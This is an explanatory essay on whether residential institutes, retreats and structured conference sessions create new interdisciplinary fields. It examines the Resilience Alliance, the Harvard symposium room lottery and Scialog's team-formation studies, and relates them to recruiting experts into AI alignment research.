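# How residential research institutes have seeded new interdisciplinary fields, and what that means for AI alignment

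## What residential institutes are and how their effects are measured

A residential institute is a research centre whose visitors live on or near the site and work there for weeks to years, usually free of teaching. The education reformer Abraham Flexner founded the first, the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, New Jersey, in 1930. *The Institutes for Advanced Study and Open Science* (Van Geelen and Garsten, 2026) cites an estimate that 150 institutes have since followed its example. Shorter meetings, from week-long retreats to conferences in remote places, have also developed around these institutes. Both rest on much the same hope, that researchers who would otherwise never have met will produce something their home departments could not. The question is whether people who live and think together for a while start fields that would not otherwise exist.

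Anyone deciding whether to fund an institute needs to know the difference between what happened there and what would have happened without it, which is hard to measure. *The Global Diversity of Institutes for Advanced Study* (Padberg, 2020) reports that scholars planned, began or finished about 2,000 books at the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences (CASBS) at Stanford, including Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* and John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. But Rawls would very likely have finished his book without CASBS, so the number of books doesn't measure the institute's effect.

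The answer has practical value for researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Computer scientists do most of this work, but at least three other kinds of expert have relevant knowledge. Complex-systems researchers study how many interacting parts produce collective behaviour that nobody designed, and large populations of AI agents may behave this way. Neuroscientists have spent decades inferring what a network of cells computes from recordings of its activity, and alignment researchers face a similar problem with artificial networks. Economists have a well-developed theory of how to delegate a task to someone who has different aims and cannot be fully monitored.

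### The formats, by length of stay and number of people

The fellowship year is among the longest formats. Most later institutes copied the model of CASBS, which opened in 1954. It has no permanent research staff and hosts forty to fifty fellows for an academic year, each with their own project. CASBS (2026) announced 36 scholars for 2026–27, from fields that include economics, neuroscience, law and music, and by October the class had reached 40, according to Social Science Space's *Fellowships* listing. A variant replaces the individual projects with a shared one. The Center for Interdisciplinary Research (ZiF) in Bielefeld, Germany, gives no individual stipends. Two or three convenors propose a topic and choose members from several disciplines, and the group works at the centre for a year.

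A synthesis centre takes much less of each participant's time. It hosts visiting teams, called working groups, that combine existing data and theory instead of collecting new data. Each group meets several times over two or three years, and its members go home in between. *Working groups, gender, and publication impact of Canada's ecology and evolution faculty* (2025) reports that the National Center for Ecological Analysis and Synthesis (NCEAS), founded in 1995, was the first such centre in ecology and evolution, that there are now 16 worldwide, and that a working group typically has 5 to 15 people. Since 2014, CASBS has also hosted groups that return at intervals for three to five years, including one on the ethics and governance of AI.

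Retreats last for days. Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in a manor house in rural Saarland, holds seminars of about 30 or 45 people for half a week to a week. Up to four researchers propose a topic and a guest list, the centre's directorate reviews both, and attendance is by personal invitation only. Schloss Dagstuhl's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 80 seminars and workshops in 2025, the most so far. Some topics return so regularly that the centre says their seminars have virtually become institutions. These recurring retreats are the kind most like a synthesis centre's working group.

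Secluded conferences keep the isolation and the shared meals but admit more people. The Gordon Research Conferences, which began in 1931, cap each meeting at 200 people. The chair selects attendees from those who apply, the talks present unpublished work, and afternoons are left free for informal conversation. Gordon Research Conferences' *About GRC* counts more than 395 meetings a year, including the seminars for graduate students and postdocs that precede many of the conferences. Matchmaking workshops are smaller and have the narrower purpose of forming new research teams. Scialog, an American series for early-career scientists, brings several dozen of them together for a few days of assigned discussions and offers seed money to teams that form at the meeting.

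At a large conference, thousands of people choose among parallel sessions and decide for themselves whom to meet. NeurIPS, the main machine-learning meeting, drew 1,354 people in 2010. NeurIPS (2025) counted about 26,400 registrants, 5,290 posters and more than 60 workshops at that year's meeting. For the 2026 meeting, NeurIPS (2026) announced a main site in Sydney and satellites in Atlanta and Paris. Researchers from other fields also speak at NeurIPS. The six invited speakers in 2025 included a complexity researcher from the Santa Fe Institute, a theoretical neuroscientist and a sociologist. But a lecture to an audience that large may not lead anyone to work with the lecturer.

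### Four outcomes that people confuse

Directors and funders use the word "success" for at least four things: new acquaintances, new co-authored work, work that integrates disciplines, and a field that reproduces itself. An institute can succeed at one of these and fail at the next.

Even acquaintance, which should be the easiest effect to produce, does not follow from putting people in the same building. At the Princeton institute, members of each school sit together at lunch, and Padberg reports that several attempts by the administration to mix the tables have failed. Centres that recruit people for interdisciplinary work seem to do better. The National Academies' *Facilitating Interdisciplinary Research* (2005) describes a network study of six such centres, in which the Hybrid Vigor Institute, a research organisation, surveyed people about their relationship with every other person in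 their centre. On average, they had formed 84 percent of their current ties after joining, though this is weaker evidence than it sounds because most people meet most of their colleagues after taking a job. More useful for planning a meeting is the finding that people tended not to deal with more than 15 others, whatever the size of the group. The study did not match these ties with results, so it does not show whether they led to any.

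A joint paper is better evidence, because it shows that two people finished some work together. But it may not combine disciplines. For example, two ecologists from different universities might meet at a synthesis centre and publish a paper that is entirely within ecology.

Integration means that the theory, methods or data of one discipline change the work done in another. Inviting people from different disciplines does not guarantee it. *Interdisciplinary collaboration from diverse science teams can produce significant outcomes* (Specht and Crowston, 2022) studied 22 scientific working groups and found that diverse teams produced more papers and citations, and that diversity had this effect by making the collaboration itself more interdisciplinary. With only 22 groups, this evidence is suggestive at most, but it fits a common experience on panels, where speakers present their own disciplines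 without engaging with the others.

A self-reproducing field has its own posts, journals, societies and training, so it continues to recruit after its founders retire or lose interest. Becoming such a field is called institutionalisation, and plenty of good research never reaches that point. After the carbon molecule C60 was discovered in the 1980s, many researchers began studying it and other fullerenes. According to the National Academies, they had done much of the basic work within five to eight years, and the fullerene centres closed or changed their subject; the one at Rice University became a nanotechnology centre. Some institutes do not want to create a permanent specialism. Helmut Schelsky, the sociologist who conceived the Bielefeld centre, thought that permanent interdisciplinary institutes eventually lose the benefits of interdisciplinary work, and wanted temporary groups instead.

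### Tools for measuring the effect

Most of the evidence comes from bibliometrics, the measurement of research through publications, co-authorship and citations. Co-authorship counts show who has published with whom and when they first did so, but they miss conversations that changed someone's mind and projects abandoned before submission. Citation counts show how much attention a paper received from other papers, which depends heavily on the kind of paper. In the Canadian data, working-group papers collected 4.4 times as many citations as other papers, but more than 97 percent of them were syntheses, which attract more citations than primary research regardless of who writes them. Comparing papers of the same type narrows the gap but does not eliminate it.

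Many studies summarize a researcher's career with the H-index, a crude measure. A researcher has an H-index of 20 when 20 of their papers have each been cited at least 20 times. The Canadian researchers chose it because it is widely used, but they say they do not recommend it.

Attributing a change to the meeting is harder than counting, and the simplest design for it is a before-and-after comparison. The Canadian study tracked the H-index of 183 ecology and evolution faculty who had published from a working group. It rose by 1.44 points a year in the five years before the first such publication and by 1.64 afterwards, which is 14 percent faster. Each researcher serves as their own control, so fixed traits such as talent or temperament can't explain the difference. The comparison doesn't rule out factors that change over time. Someone may join a working group just as their career is taking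 off, and citation rates across science have climbed for decades, which makes any later period look better.

Matched controls address that second worry. For each participant, the analyst finds a non-participant of the same discipline, career stage and earlier output, and compares the two. But the analyst can match only on recorded traits, and no database records how willing a researcher is to talk to strangers. Rejected applicants make a better comparison group than the general population of researchers, because they too wanted to come. There are often many of them. The Radcliffe Institute at Harvard admitted 3.7 percent of applicants for 2019–20, according to Harvard Magazine's *Radcliffe Institute Announces 2019-2020 Fellows* (2019), which implies about 1,500 applications for a class of 55.

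Difference-in-differences combines the two designs and needs only four numbers. Suppose an evaluator counts new co-authors from other disciplines, per ten researchers per year, for the people who attended a retreat and for matched people who did not. (The figures are invented.)

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attended the retreat | 10 | 25 | +15 |
| Did not attend | 8 | 14 | +6 |

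Comparing the attendees before and after the retreat gives an estimated effect of 15 new co-authors. Comparing the two groups afterwards gives 25 − 14 = 11. The difference-in-differences estimate is (25 − 10) − (14 − 8) = 9, which removes both the attendees' initial lead and the increase common to both groups. It assumes that the attendees would also have gained 6 without the retreat. Economists call this the parallel-trends assumption, and it fails if the organisers picked people whose number of co-authors was already rising faster. In that case, some of the 9 is due to whom the organisers selected rather than to the retreat.

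In a natural experiment, an outside event determines who attends a meeting, rather than the organisers or the researchers. For example, a storm might close some airports on the eve of a retreat, so that guests from one region arrive and guests from another do not. All of them had accepted invitations, and the storm kept some away for reasons unrelated to their careers. If those who attended go on to collaborate more than those who stayed at home, the retreat is the most likely reason. Such events are rare, and at a retreat of thirty people a storm might keep away only five or six, too few to show anything but a very large effect. The best causal evidence therefore tends to come from large meetings, even though the strongest claims are about small ones.

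### Who gets invited, and which gatherings leave a record

A selection effect is a difference that comes from who was invited rather than from what the meeting did. Organizers choose the participants in every format above except the large conference, and in several they choose people for the same qualities that an evaluator later measures. The Canadian study is unusual in estimating how strong this selection is. Among 1,244 faculty, each additional point of H-index was associated with a 7 percent higher rate of first joining a working group, after accounting for career stage. The top quarter of these researchers had a mean H-index of 25 and the bottom quarter a mean of 5, and 7 percent compounded over twenty points makes the rate nearly four times as high. A simple comparison of members with non-members would therefore find that members do better even if the groups had no effect.

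Surveys add their own selection bias, since people choose whether to answer. Paul Bolger, who manages an environmental research institute in Cork, surveyed two hundred faculty at three American sustainability institutes, and more than four in five indicated that their institute had made possible interdisciplinary work that their home school would not have. They may well be right, but they were judging an organisation they belonged to, and nobody asked the colleagues who had never joined. The Canadian study gives a rough idea of how much survey respondents can differ from the population. In its database, 15 percent of researchers had an identifiable working-group publication. In its survey, 54 percent of the women and 64 percent of the men reported having been in a group. Only 14.7 percent of the people invited completed that survey properly. Part of the gap arises because the database includes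 retired researchers and some groups never published. The rest is probably because people who had been in a group were more likely to respond.

Whole gatherings are subject to the same problem, in the form of survivorship bias. Retreats that found a discipline are remembered in anniversaries and memoirs, while those that produce no papers are forgotten, so readers of the histories will overestimate how often retreats found disciplines. Schloss Dagstuhl keeps a collection of publications that came out of its seminars and added 153 articles to it in 2025. There is no matching collection for seminars that led nowhere, and no estimate of what the centre's guests, more than 3,000 in a normal year, would have written anyway. The centre also points out that many of its seminar topics later became very active research areas, but its reviewers select for topics at the frontier, and some of those would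 have grown without the seminars. Padberg, who manages the Bielefeld centre, credits some of its roughly sixty research groups with enormous influence on their fields and names three. A study could correct for this bias by listing every group an institute approved and finding out what became of each. Nobody seems to have done this for institutes of advanced study; Padberg found no systematic analysis of them at all.

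## How seclusion and shared time bind a research group

A retreat takes busy people away from their work for days. Its defenders usually argue that isolation removes distractions and signs of rank, which builds trust and excitement, so that people voice ideas they would keep to themselves at home and others can criticise those ideas without giving offence. The fullest study of this process concerns the Resilience Alliance, a group of ecologists and social scientists who met on remote islands. The sociologist John Parker followed the group for fifteen years and tells its story in *Island Time* (Parker 2025). The group's founder, the ecologist C. S. "Buzz" Holling, also gives a frank account of what went right and wrong in *Bubbles and Spirals* (Holling 2017).

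### From isolation to candid criticism

Isolation first helps a group keep its attention on the work. At a university, people leave between sessions to teach, answer messages or go home for dinner, interrupting productive conversations. On an island, they have nowhere else to go. Holling had experienced this as a student, when he spent summers assessing fire damage in an Ontario forest. There were no roads, electricity or contact with the outside world, so the team had only its work and one another.

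Shared free time then makes rank less visible. The Alliance held limerick contests, played music and nominated members to a mock learned society with its own T-shirt. A famous professor is probably easier to contradict after losing a limerick contest to a student.

After some days of this, people know one another well enough to risk a half-formed idea. A bad idea can hurt someone's reputation among strangers, but it is more likely to start a conversation among people who expect to meet again. Holling advised members to leave the meeting room and walk in twos and threes, talking over a question already on their minds. In a conference talk reported by Rethink, Marten Scheffer, a Dutch ecologist in the group, praised such unplanned hours as "losing time" together. In a 2012 paper about the Alliance, Parker and his fellow sociologist Edward Hackett called short, intense periods of collaboration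 in secluded places "hot spots and hot moments."

Criticism is the last link in the chain. Researchers from different disciplines need it badly, because an economist may notice a mistake that every ecologist in the room has learned to overlook. Someone who trusts the economist can take the correction as help. But this is also the weakest link, because friends may keep quiet to protect the friendship. The psychologist Irving Janis called it groupthink when close-knit groups talk themselves out of their doubts. Trust makes it easier to disagree but also makes people more reluctant to spoil the mood, and it isn't obvious which effect will be larger.

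### Interaction rituals and collaborative circles

This account rests mainly on a theory that the sociologist Randall Collins set out in *Interaction Ritual Chains* (2004). In his theory, a ritual needs four things: people in the same place, a boundary that keeps others out, a common focus of attention and a shared mood. The attention and mood then strengthen each other. People's speech and movements synchronize, and their excitement grows into what Émile Durkheim, a founder of sociology, called collective effervescence. Participants leave with solidarity, symbols that stand for the group, a feeling that it would be wrong to betray those symbols, and what Collins calls emotional energy, a mixture of confidence and drive.

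An island supplies the place and the boundary by geography, and the T-shirt is a membership symbol of exactly the kind Collins describes. The theory also explains why one retreat is rarely enough. Emotional energy fades, so a group has to meet again to renew it, which is why Collins speaks of chains. (How often teams should meet is partly a statistical question, and the data come from synthesis centres.)

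A group can meet all four conditions even if its ideas are wrong. A football crowd meets them, and so would a week-long retreat devoted to a false theory. Collins can explain why researchers come home eager to work on an idea, but the idea still has to hold up to scrutiny outside the group.

*Between Two Rituals* (2026), an article in the *American Sociological Review*, observes that scholars depict interaction rituals in radically different ways, and its subtitle names two of these, face and effervescence. "Face" is Erving Goffman's word for the dignity that people protect in one another through tact. At a retreat, people who are protecting face will let a weak argument pass, whereas people caught up in a shared problem may interrupt and correct each other without noticing that they are being rude. So a report that a group had strong rituals doesn't show whether its members criticised each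 other more or less.

Michael Farrell's *Collaborative Circles* (2001) follows groups over years rather than hours. Farrell studied circles of friends such as the French Impressionists and the Inklings, the Oxford writers around C. S. Lewis and J. R. R. Tolkien. In a typical circle, friends gather, reject the authorities in their field, work out a vision of their own, do their creative work, promote it together, drift apart and sometimes reunite. The most fragile ideas tend to appear between two people who trust each other, which fits Holling's advice about walks.

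The Alliance does not fully fit Farrell's theory. His circles usually consist of young people of similar standing, but Holling was around sixty and held an endowed chair when the island meetings began. In 2013, the sociologist Ugo Corte used a study of an emerging sport to propose a refinement that gives more weight to how a circle obtains resources. Holling would surely have agreed, since much of his advice on running a group concerns money. Farrell also picked circles that history remembers, so his stages may describe failed circles just as well.

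Parker's contribution is to apply such ideas to theory groups, small groups that develop a new scientific theory and work together to get it accepted. Earlier researchers had mostly studied these groups by mapping who collaborated with whom. Parker (2025) argues in *Introduction* that such maps miss the small-group interactions from which new ideas emerge. He treats theory groups as small groups, as engines of collective action and, more provocatively, as collectives based on faith. The last label makes some sense because members commit years to an idea before anyone can show that it works, and shared conviction helps them persist when colleagues at home think they are wasting their time.

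### The Resilience Alliance on its islands

Holling, who published the concept of resilience in 1973, used the term for a system's capacity to absorb disturbance without flipping into a different state. He watched a pond behind his house in Florida flip. It had been clear and attracted eight species of wading birds, but over three years it filled with algae and duckweed, and the birds left. In the 1990s he wanted to know whether a few dozen ecosystems, from Australian savannas to the Baltic Sea, followed common rules, and whether ecologists and economists disagreed mainly because they studied different scales.

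The MacArthur Foundation paid for a project on that question. A core of five or six researchers ran studies around the world and met every ten to fifteen months with economists, mathematicians and social scientists, usually on an island. After five years, by Holling's count, the participants had published more than a hundred papers, and the central work went into four books. They first planned a permanent organisation on Little St. Simons Island, off the coast of Georgia. Holling dates its founding to 1997, while de Vos, Quinlan and colleagues (2025), in *Welcome home! Introducing SocSES*, say it became a formal organisation in 1999.

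The Alliance had no written rules, but Holling later identified the habits that had mattered. The founders looked for people who were "good on islands". They capped membership at twenty research groups, about a hundred people in nine countries, and the Alliance owned no property. Each group paid dues, at first $15,000 a year and later $7,000, so the organisation could survive without grants. Holling raised money for bolder projects from private foundations and avoided governments, which he found too fearful of failure. The Alliance's only permanent creation was a peer-reviewed online journal, now called *Ecology and Society*.

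The best-known of the four books is *Panarchy*, named after the group's central theory. Holling had already described an adaptive cycle in which a system grows, becomes rigid, collapses and renews itself. The theory links such cycles at different scales. Large, slow systems usually constrain small, fast ones, as a forest regulates the temperature around each tree. But sometimes the small ones overturn the large, as when an outbreak of spruce budworm, an insect, ravages the forest.

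Holling's account of the economists shows that meeting on an island integrated the group only in part. The economists preferred models with one or two variables, which they could solve mathematically, but Holling thought a complex system needed at least five. Some of his economist friends told him that reviewers for their journals would not accept that many. Holling found their book too limiting but paid for it generously, partly to keep them engaged. Meanwhile, he and three others, including the economist William "Buz" Brock, went ahead with *Panarchy*. The meetings produced real integration among those four. But years of shared meals did not change what economics journals would publish, and the other economists still had their careers to consider.

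The group clearly became influential. Members set up research centres at home, including the Stockholm Resilience Centre. De Vos and colleagues also credit the Alliance with helping to seed a synthesis centre in the United States, and say that the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, a 2005 global review of the state of ecosystems, drew on the Alliance's work. In November 2025 the Stockholm centre and two partners launched nine insights about resilience, refined with more than 160 decision-makers from 134 organisations, according to the Global Resilience Partnership, one of the partners. This reach shows that the theory group built effective organisations, but it is weaker evidence that the theory is correct, because those same organisations do much of the promoting.

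### What cohesion cost

"Good on islands" is a test of sociability as well as talent. It favours people who enjoy limericks and can leave their families for a week, and it may exclude a brilliant researcher who hates both. According to De Vos and colleagues, this closeness has also affected the wider field, now called social-ecological systems. Its scholars cite mainly one another and often overlook research from outside the dominant networks, and many early-career researchers do not know how to join. Two of the Alliance's founders, Carl Folke and Stephen Carpenter, are co-authors, which gives their account some credibility. But the group was also launching a new society to fix these problems, so it had a reason to stress them.

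Outsiders were often unconvinced. Holling admits that only a few ecologists, social scientists and economists accepted panarchy enough to test it further, and says that many traditional ecologists were critical because they did not understand its foundations. That may be true of some, but even Jon Schnute, the neighbour and fellow scientist who edited Holling's memoir, doubted at first that resilience had the theoretical foundations a science needs. A group that explains criticism as misunderstanding will learn less from it, even if its members criticise one another freely in private.

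Social scientists also questioned how well resilience thinking engages with social theory, and Garry Peterson acknowledged in a notice on the Alliance's website that such critiques persist. Political critics went further and argued that the idea suits governments that prefer markets to planning. A more sweeping version of this charge links resilience to the rise of neoliberalism. *Towards a "Science of Surprise"*, a paper for a history of science meeting in July 2026, disputes that version by tracing the theory to ecologists in postwar Canada.

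As more people adopted the vocabulary, its meaning became less precise. De Vos and colleagues list conceptual fragmentation among the field's main problems. The group's purpose was to join social and ecological analysis. Critics faulted much of the earlier work for neglecting power and culture, yet many self-described social-ecological studies contain no ecological variables.

Growth also strained relations within the Alliance. Holling stepped down in 1999. His successor, Brian Walker, expanded the membership and created a network of young scholars with recent doctorates, who mostly had to find their own money to attend meetings. Holling hoped that whoever led the young scholars would one day lead the whole Alliance. International conferences drew about 300 people in Stockholm, 500 in Arizona in 2011 and 1,000 in Montpellier in 2014. When Walker gave up the scientific leadership, the group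 struggled to replace him and considered adding a business arm or running large field tests of panarchy. Holling reports that only one of three proposed projects started.

Parker (2025), in *Collapse*, follows the last three island meetings, when the members were trying to turn a circle of friends into a formal organisation without losing the friendships or the customs. They split over the group's future, and their shared faith weakened, which Parker compares to secularisation. Using the group's own theory, he concludes that the Alliance became stuck in a resilient but undesirable state. The members decided to disband and reorganise.

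The Alliance and a partner network now lead a quite different body, the Society for Social-Ecological Systems, which the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Introducing SocSES* (2025) describes as being for educators, practitioners and students as well as researchers. It has regional hubs, a hub for early-career members and a governing board, which will take advice from a small group of "elders". De Vos and colleagues explain that the older networks were deliberately flexible, which encouraged innovation and strong relationships but now makes it hard for them to grow or support newcomers. The new society may well be fairer and last longer, but it gives up the small, closed membership that its founders once thought essential, so it is unclear whether it can also produce something as original as *Panarchy*.

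### How much one group can show about cause

Ethnography, the long-term observation of people in their own setting, can answer questions that publication counts cannot. An observer in the room can record who raised an idea, what the group had been doing just before and how the others responded. Parker (2025), in *Case Study and Methods*, draws on five sets of data gathered over time, so he can compare the group at different points. If members voiced riskier ideas after days of shared living than on the first morning, that would support the proposed chain of effects. But the study covers only one theory group, and Parker writes about it because it became influential, so survivorship bias applies here too.

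The main ideas also predate the island meetings. Holling defined resilience about twenty years before the meetings began, and he sketched the adaptive cycle in the early 1980s while directing an institute in Austria. The meetings may have helped to link the cycles across scales and bring in other disciplines. That smaller contribution would still matter to anyone who wants to start an interdisciplinary field.

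Even that claim has rival explanations. Parker describes Holling as a charismatic leader who brought to the Alliance methods for creative group work that he had refined in earlier collaborations. The group also had generous, flexible funding and members chosen for their ability to get along. Because it had all of these as well as the islands, a single case cannot separate their effects. Holling's earlier work in Florida suggests that the leader and the methods mattered a good deal. Over eighteen months, he and his colleagues held workshops on the Everglades with about 25 experts from rival institutions, building a shared computer model of the wetland. At a final meeting in Orlando, they got the opposing interests to talk openly, although a lawyer threatened to shut the meeting down. They did this without meeting on an island, though the comparison is rough because their aim was to settle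 a policy dispute rather than develop a theory.

Before the group collapsed, its members held their last three meetings on islands, as they always had, and still could not agree on a direction. Seclusion was therefore not enough to keep the group creative once its size, purpose and leadership had changed. It may have been necessary in the early years, but this case does not show whether it was.

By the end, the group's leaders were asking Parker at pivotal moments for guidance based on his research, and he acknowledges that his answers shaped their decisions. This makes the final chapters a poor test of his theory, because the people he was studying had heard it from him. He relies partly on what Holling told him for the early history, and Holling wrote his own memoir roughly twenty years after the first meetings. Collins calls the book crucial reading on the sociology of creativity, but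 Parker's approach owes much to Collins, so this praise is not independent confirmation.

In 2013 Parker and Hackett were planning a broader study, which McBeath describes in *Professors study social dynamics of scientific collaborations*. Scientists at several research centres would wear sensors that recorded movement, tone of voice and interruptions, and Parker and Hackett would combine these data with interviews and surveys. The results could show whether members of successful teams interrupt each other more, or speak more equally, than members of unsuccessful ones, but not whether seclusion was the reason for their success. To test that, a funder with twenty similar teams could send ten, chosen at random, to an island and have the other ten follow the same programme in a hotel near their offices, sleeping at home, and then compare what the teams had produced five years later.

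## How being placed in the same conversation leads to new teams

Assigning researchers to different rooms by lottery costs almost nothing, whereas sending whole teams to islands that way would be slow and expensive. Room assignments can answer the narrower question of whether a conversation makes two researchers more likely to work together or future partners simply seek each other out. In a handful of studies, chance or an organiser decided who met and the researchers had little say, which removes most of the selection effect.

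### A lottery for rooms at Harvard

In early 2012, a team of economists and physicians built an experiment into a grant competition at Harvard Medical School (Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, 2017, *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*). The school offered up to $800,000 for new clinical uses of advanced medical imaging. Such projects need imaging specialists, who know the machines, and clinicians, who know the diseases. Anyone who wanted to apply had to attend one of three evening symposia.

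Each evening opened with a half-hour introduction. The organisers then sent each participant to one of four rooms, chosen at random, with 28 to 43 people in each. Everyone had a poster describing an idea. Half the room stood beside their posters for 45 minutes while the other half walked around, and after a break they swapped. All 402 participants later received a booklet with everyone's posters and contact details, so the main difference for people who had shared a room was the 90 minutes they had to talk.

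The researchers then counted how many pairs of people who had attended on the same night appeared on the same grant application.

| | Possible pairs | Applied together | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same room | 6,702 | 19 | 0.283% |
| Different rooms | 19,962 | 33 | 0.165% |

If sharing a room had made no difference, about 11 of the same-room pairs would have applied together, so the sessions seem to have produced about eight extra partnerships. The working paper, *Colocation and Scientific Collaboration* (Boudreau, Ganguli and colleagues, 2012), reports an increase of almost 70 percent, while the published version reports 75 percent. Both give the same numbers of joint applications, which imply an increase of about 71 percent, so the difference seems to be due to rounding.

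Eight partnerships are little evidence for a theory. The published paper reports a 95 percent confidence interval of 4 to 112 percent for the effect. But in the simplest version of the analysis, the estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level, so a 95 percent interval would include zero. The effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

It is still surprising that 90 minutes had any effect, because these people worked in one university system, mostly within a few miles of each other, and could already look one another up in an online database. Economists call the effort of finding a suitable partner a search cost, and Boudreau and colleagues conclude that search costs are high even under these favourable conditions. They are presumably higher for researchers in different disciplines, who attend different conferences and read different journals.

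The extra partnerships, however, formed within clinical areas rather than across them. Of the 19 same-room pairs who applied together, 11 worked in the same clinical area, such as neurology or oncology, compared with 9 of the 33 pairs from different rooms. For pairs in different clinical areas, the estimated effect of sharing a room was close to zero. Differences in professional role seem to have mattered less, since sharing a room helped an imaging specialist and a clinician about as much as it helped two clinicians. People with different skills may therefore team up readily if they already care about the same problem, though 19 pairs are far too few to establish this.

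Such subgroup results can be fragile. The working paper also reported larger effects for pairs who had published together before and for pairs that included a woman, but neither difference was statistically significant in the published version. The result for clinical areas appears in both versions.

### What remained six years later

Applying for a grant together is an early form of collaboration that takes little commitment. In *Engineering serendipity* (2020), Lane, Ganguli and colleagues tracked the publications of 306 of the participants from 2013 to 2018. These scientists had worn electronic badges that recorded when two people stood face to face within about a metre, so the researchers knew who had talked as well as who had shared a room. On average, sharing a room had no detectable effect on how many papers two people later wrote together.

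The headline result is that talking led to an estimated 1.2 more joint papers among pairs whose fields partly overlapped. People choose whom to talk to even within a room, so the researchers used the random room assignments to estimate the effect of talking. But the 95 percent interval for that estimate runs from −0.2 to 2.6. Only 1.9 percent of pairs, or about 300, had partly overlapping fields, and perhaps 80 of those had shared a room.

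After talking, pairs from the same field wrote about one fewer joint paper and cited each other less. Lane and colleagues attribute this to competition, since scientists who discover that a colleague is working on the same thing may want to set their own work apart. That is plausible in medicine, where many groups pursue the same results. But the model predicts minus 2.2 citations for a same-field pair who talked, which is impossible, so it fits these pairs poorly and I would not trust its exact numbers.

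If the pattern holds, it is the opposite of the pattern for grant applications, where same-field pairs gained the most. Lane and colleagues suggest that common ground helps people who have a few weeks to write a proposal, while complementary expertise matters more over several years.

Ideas may also spread without a team. Librarians and software tag medical papers with standard subject keywords, and the researchers measured how often one scientist's old keywords appeared in another's later papers. Among pairs who already shared a moderate number of keywords, talking raised this rate from about 4 percent to almost 8 percent. It made no measurable difference for pairs who shared very few or very many.

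### Reviewers who served together

The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, asks panels of scientists to judge its grant applications. Wei Yang Tham's *The Effect of Temporary Colocation on Knowledge Flows* uses the timing of panel service to estimate whether reviewers cite each other more after they meet. Whether two scientists serve at the same time is partly an accident of scheduling, so it should have little to do with how much they would have cited each other anyway. Pairs who served together later cited each other more. The effect lasted up to ten years and grew with the number of times they had met, which suggests that familiarity matters, not just awareness of the other person.

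This design is weaker than a lottery because the timing of service is not randomly assigned. The result is also hard to reconcile with the Harvard study, in which talking seemed to reduce citations between people in the same field. One possible explanation is that panel members judge other people's applications, often more than once, whereas the Harvard scientists met for one evening while competing for the same money.

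*How Do Travel Costs Shape Collaboration?* comes closer to measuring joint work than citation counts do. In that study, collaborations rose by about 50 percent among scientists when travel between them became cheaper, and projects that combined knowledge from different subfields became more common. But cheaper travel also helps existing partners finish projects they have already started, so first meetings probably explain only part of the increase.

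### Scialog's assigned conversations

The Harvard organisers gave people a room and let them mingle. Scialog, the meeting series for early-career scientists, also decides who talks with whom. The Research Corporation for Science Advancement (RCSA), an American foundation, started it in 2010 to form teams of people who had never worked together.

Each conference lasts three days and has fewer than 70 participants. Beforehand, about 50 Fellows report how well they know one another and which topics interest them, and an algorithm uses their answers to form groups that mix disciplines and approaches. RCSA's *The Science of Scialog* describes two kinds of session. First, about ten Fellows and one or two facilitators talk for 75 minutes and find out what the others do. Then groups of three or four Fellows who don't already know one another discuss how they might work together. Andrew Feig, a programme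 director at RCSA, thinks it matters that people are given this task rather than told to "go sit and have coffee".

At the end, participants choose their own teams of two to four and apply for seed money. Between 17 and 33 percent of the proposals win funding (Zajdela and Landry, 2026, *Higher-order interactions at scientific conferences influence team formation*).

The algorithm puts together people who should have something to discuss, so a high rate of teaming up could reflect good matching rather than the conversations. But it also produces many possible schedules, and the organisers use only one. Emma Zajdela, Daniel Abrams and their colleagues compared pairs who met with pairs who would have met under another schedule. If the pairs who met form teams more often, the meeting itself is the likely reason. Zajdela and Landry call the resulting evidence of a causal link strong, though Zajdela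 also led the earlier work.

That earlier work includes a mathematical model from 2022, which the team tested on twelve conferences from 2015 to 2019. It starts from what Feig calls effective interaction time, the number of minutes two people spend in a room divided by the number of people in the conversation. It is nonlinear and includes memory effects, so its predictions depend on when two people talked as well as for how long. The model predicted teams better than linear models did.

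In the raw data, people who formed a team had interacted 63 percent more than people who did not, according to Northwestern University's *Are conferences worth the time and money?* (2022). The university also reported that small-group discussion made people eight times as likely to form a new collaboration; RCSA later put the figure at ten. These data cover only the assigned sessions, but participants also talk at meals and in breaks. Northwestern Engineering's *Study Reveals Why In-Person Conferences Still Matter in a Virtual World* (2025) notes that such informal contact plays a larger role in person than online.

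### When three people talk at once

The 2022 model deals with pairs, but many Scialog teams have three members. Zajdela and Landry therefore asked whether a trio is more likely to form if all three people have been in one conversation, or whether separate conversations between pairs do just as well. They measure interaction in a session as

interaction = length of session in minutes ÷ number of people in the group.

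A 30-minute conversation among three people thus counts as 10 scaled minutes, as does a 90-minute conversation among nine. The formula assumes that interaction is mutual and proportional to the time people spend listening to one another, and that everyone speaks for equally long. The last assumption probably doesn't hold in seminars, where some people speak more than others.

The data come from the first conference in each of four series, which limits the influence of earlier acquaintance. These conferences had 49 to 64 participants, who could have formed 113,908 different trios. Only 52 trios actually formed, or about one in 2,200. Zajdela and Landry fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the logarithm of the odds that a trio forms:

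log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = −9.9 + 0.31a + 0.26b + 0.19c + 0.086d

Here p is the probability, and a is the number of scaled minutes that all three people spent in the same group. For separate conversations, b applies when all three pairs met, c when two did, and d when only one did.

For a trio with no assigned contact, every term except −9.9 is zero, and p is about 0.005 percent. Ten scaled minutes together add 10 × 0.31 = 3.1, which raises the total to −6.8 and p to about 0.11 percent. The same calculation works for the other kinds of contact.

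| Ten scaled minutes of contact | Chance of forming a team | Compared with no contact |
|---|---|---|
| All three together | 0.11% | 22 times |
| All three pairs, separately | 0.07% | 13 times |
| Two of the three pairs | 0.03% | 7 times |
| One pair | 0.01% | 2.4 times |

Three people are more likely to form a team if they all talk together than if each pair talks separately, and one conversation takes less time than three. Even so, a trio that has spent half an hour together has only about one chance in 900 of becoming a team. The model becomes implausible for longer conversations. It multiplies the odds by the same factor for every extra minute, so a trio that talked for an hour and a half would have a 35 percent chance. Zajdela and Landry leave open whether the benefit levels off.

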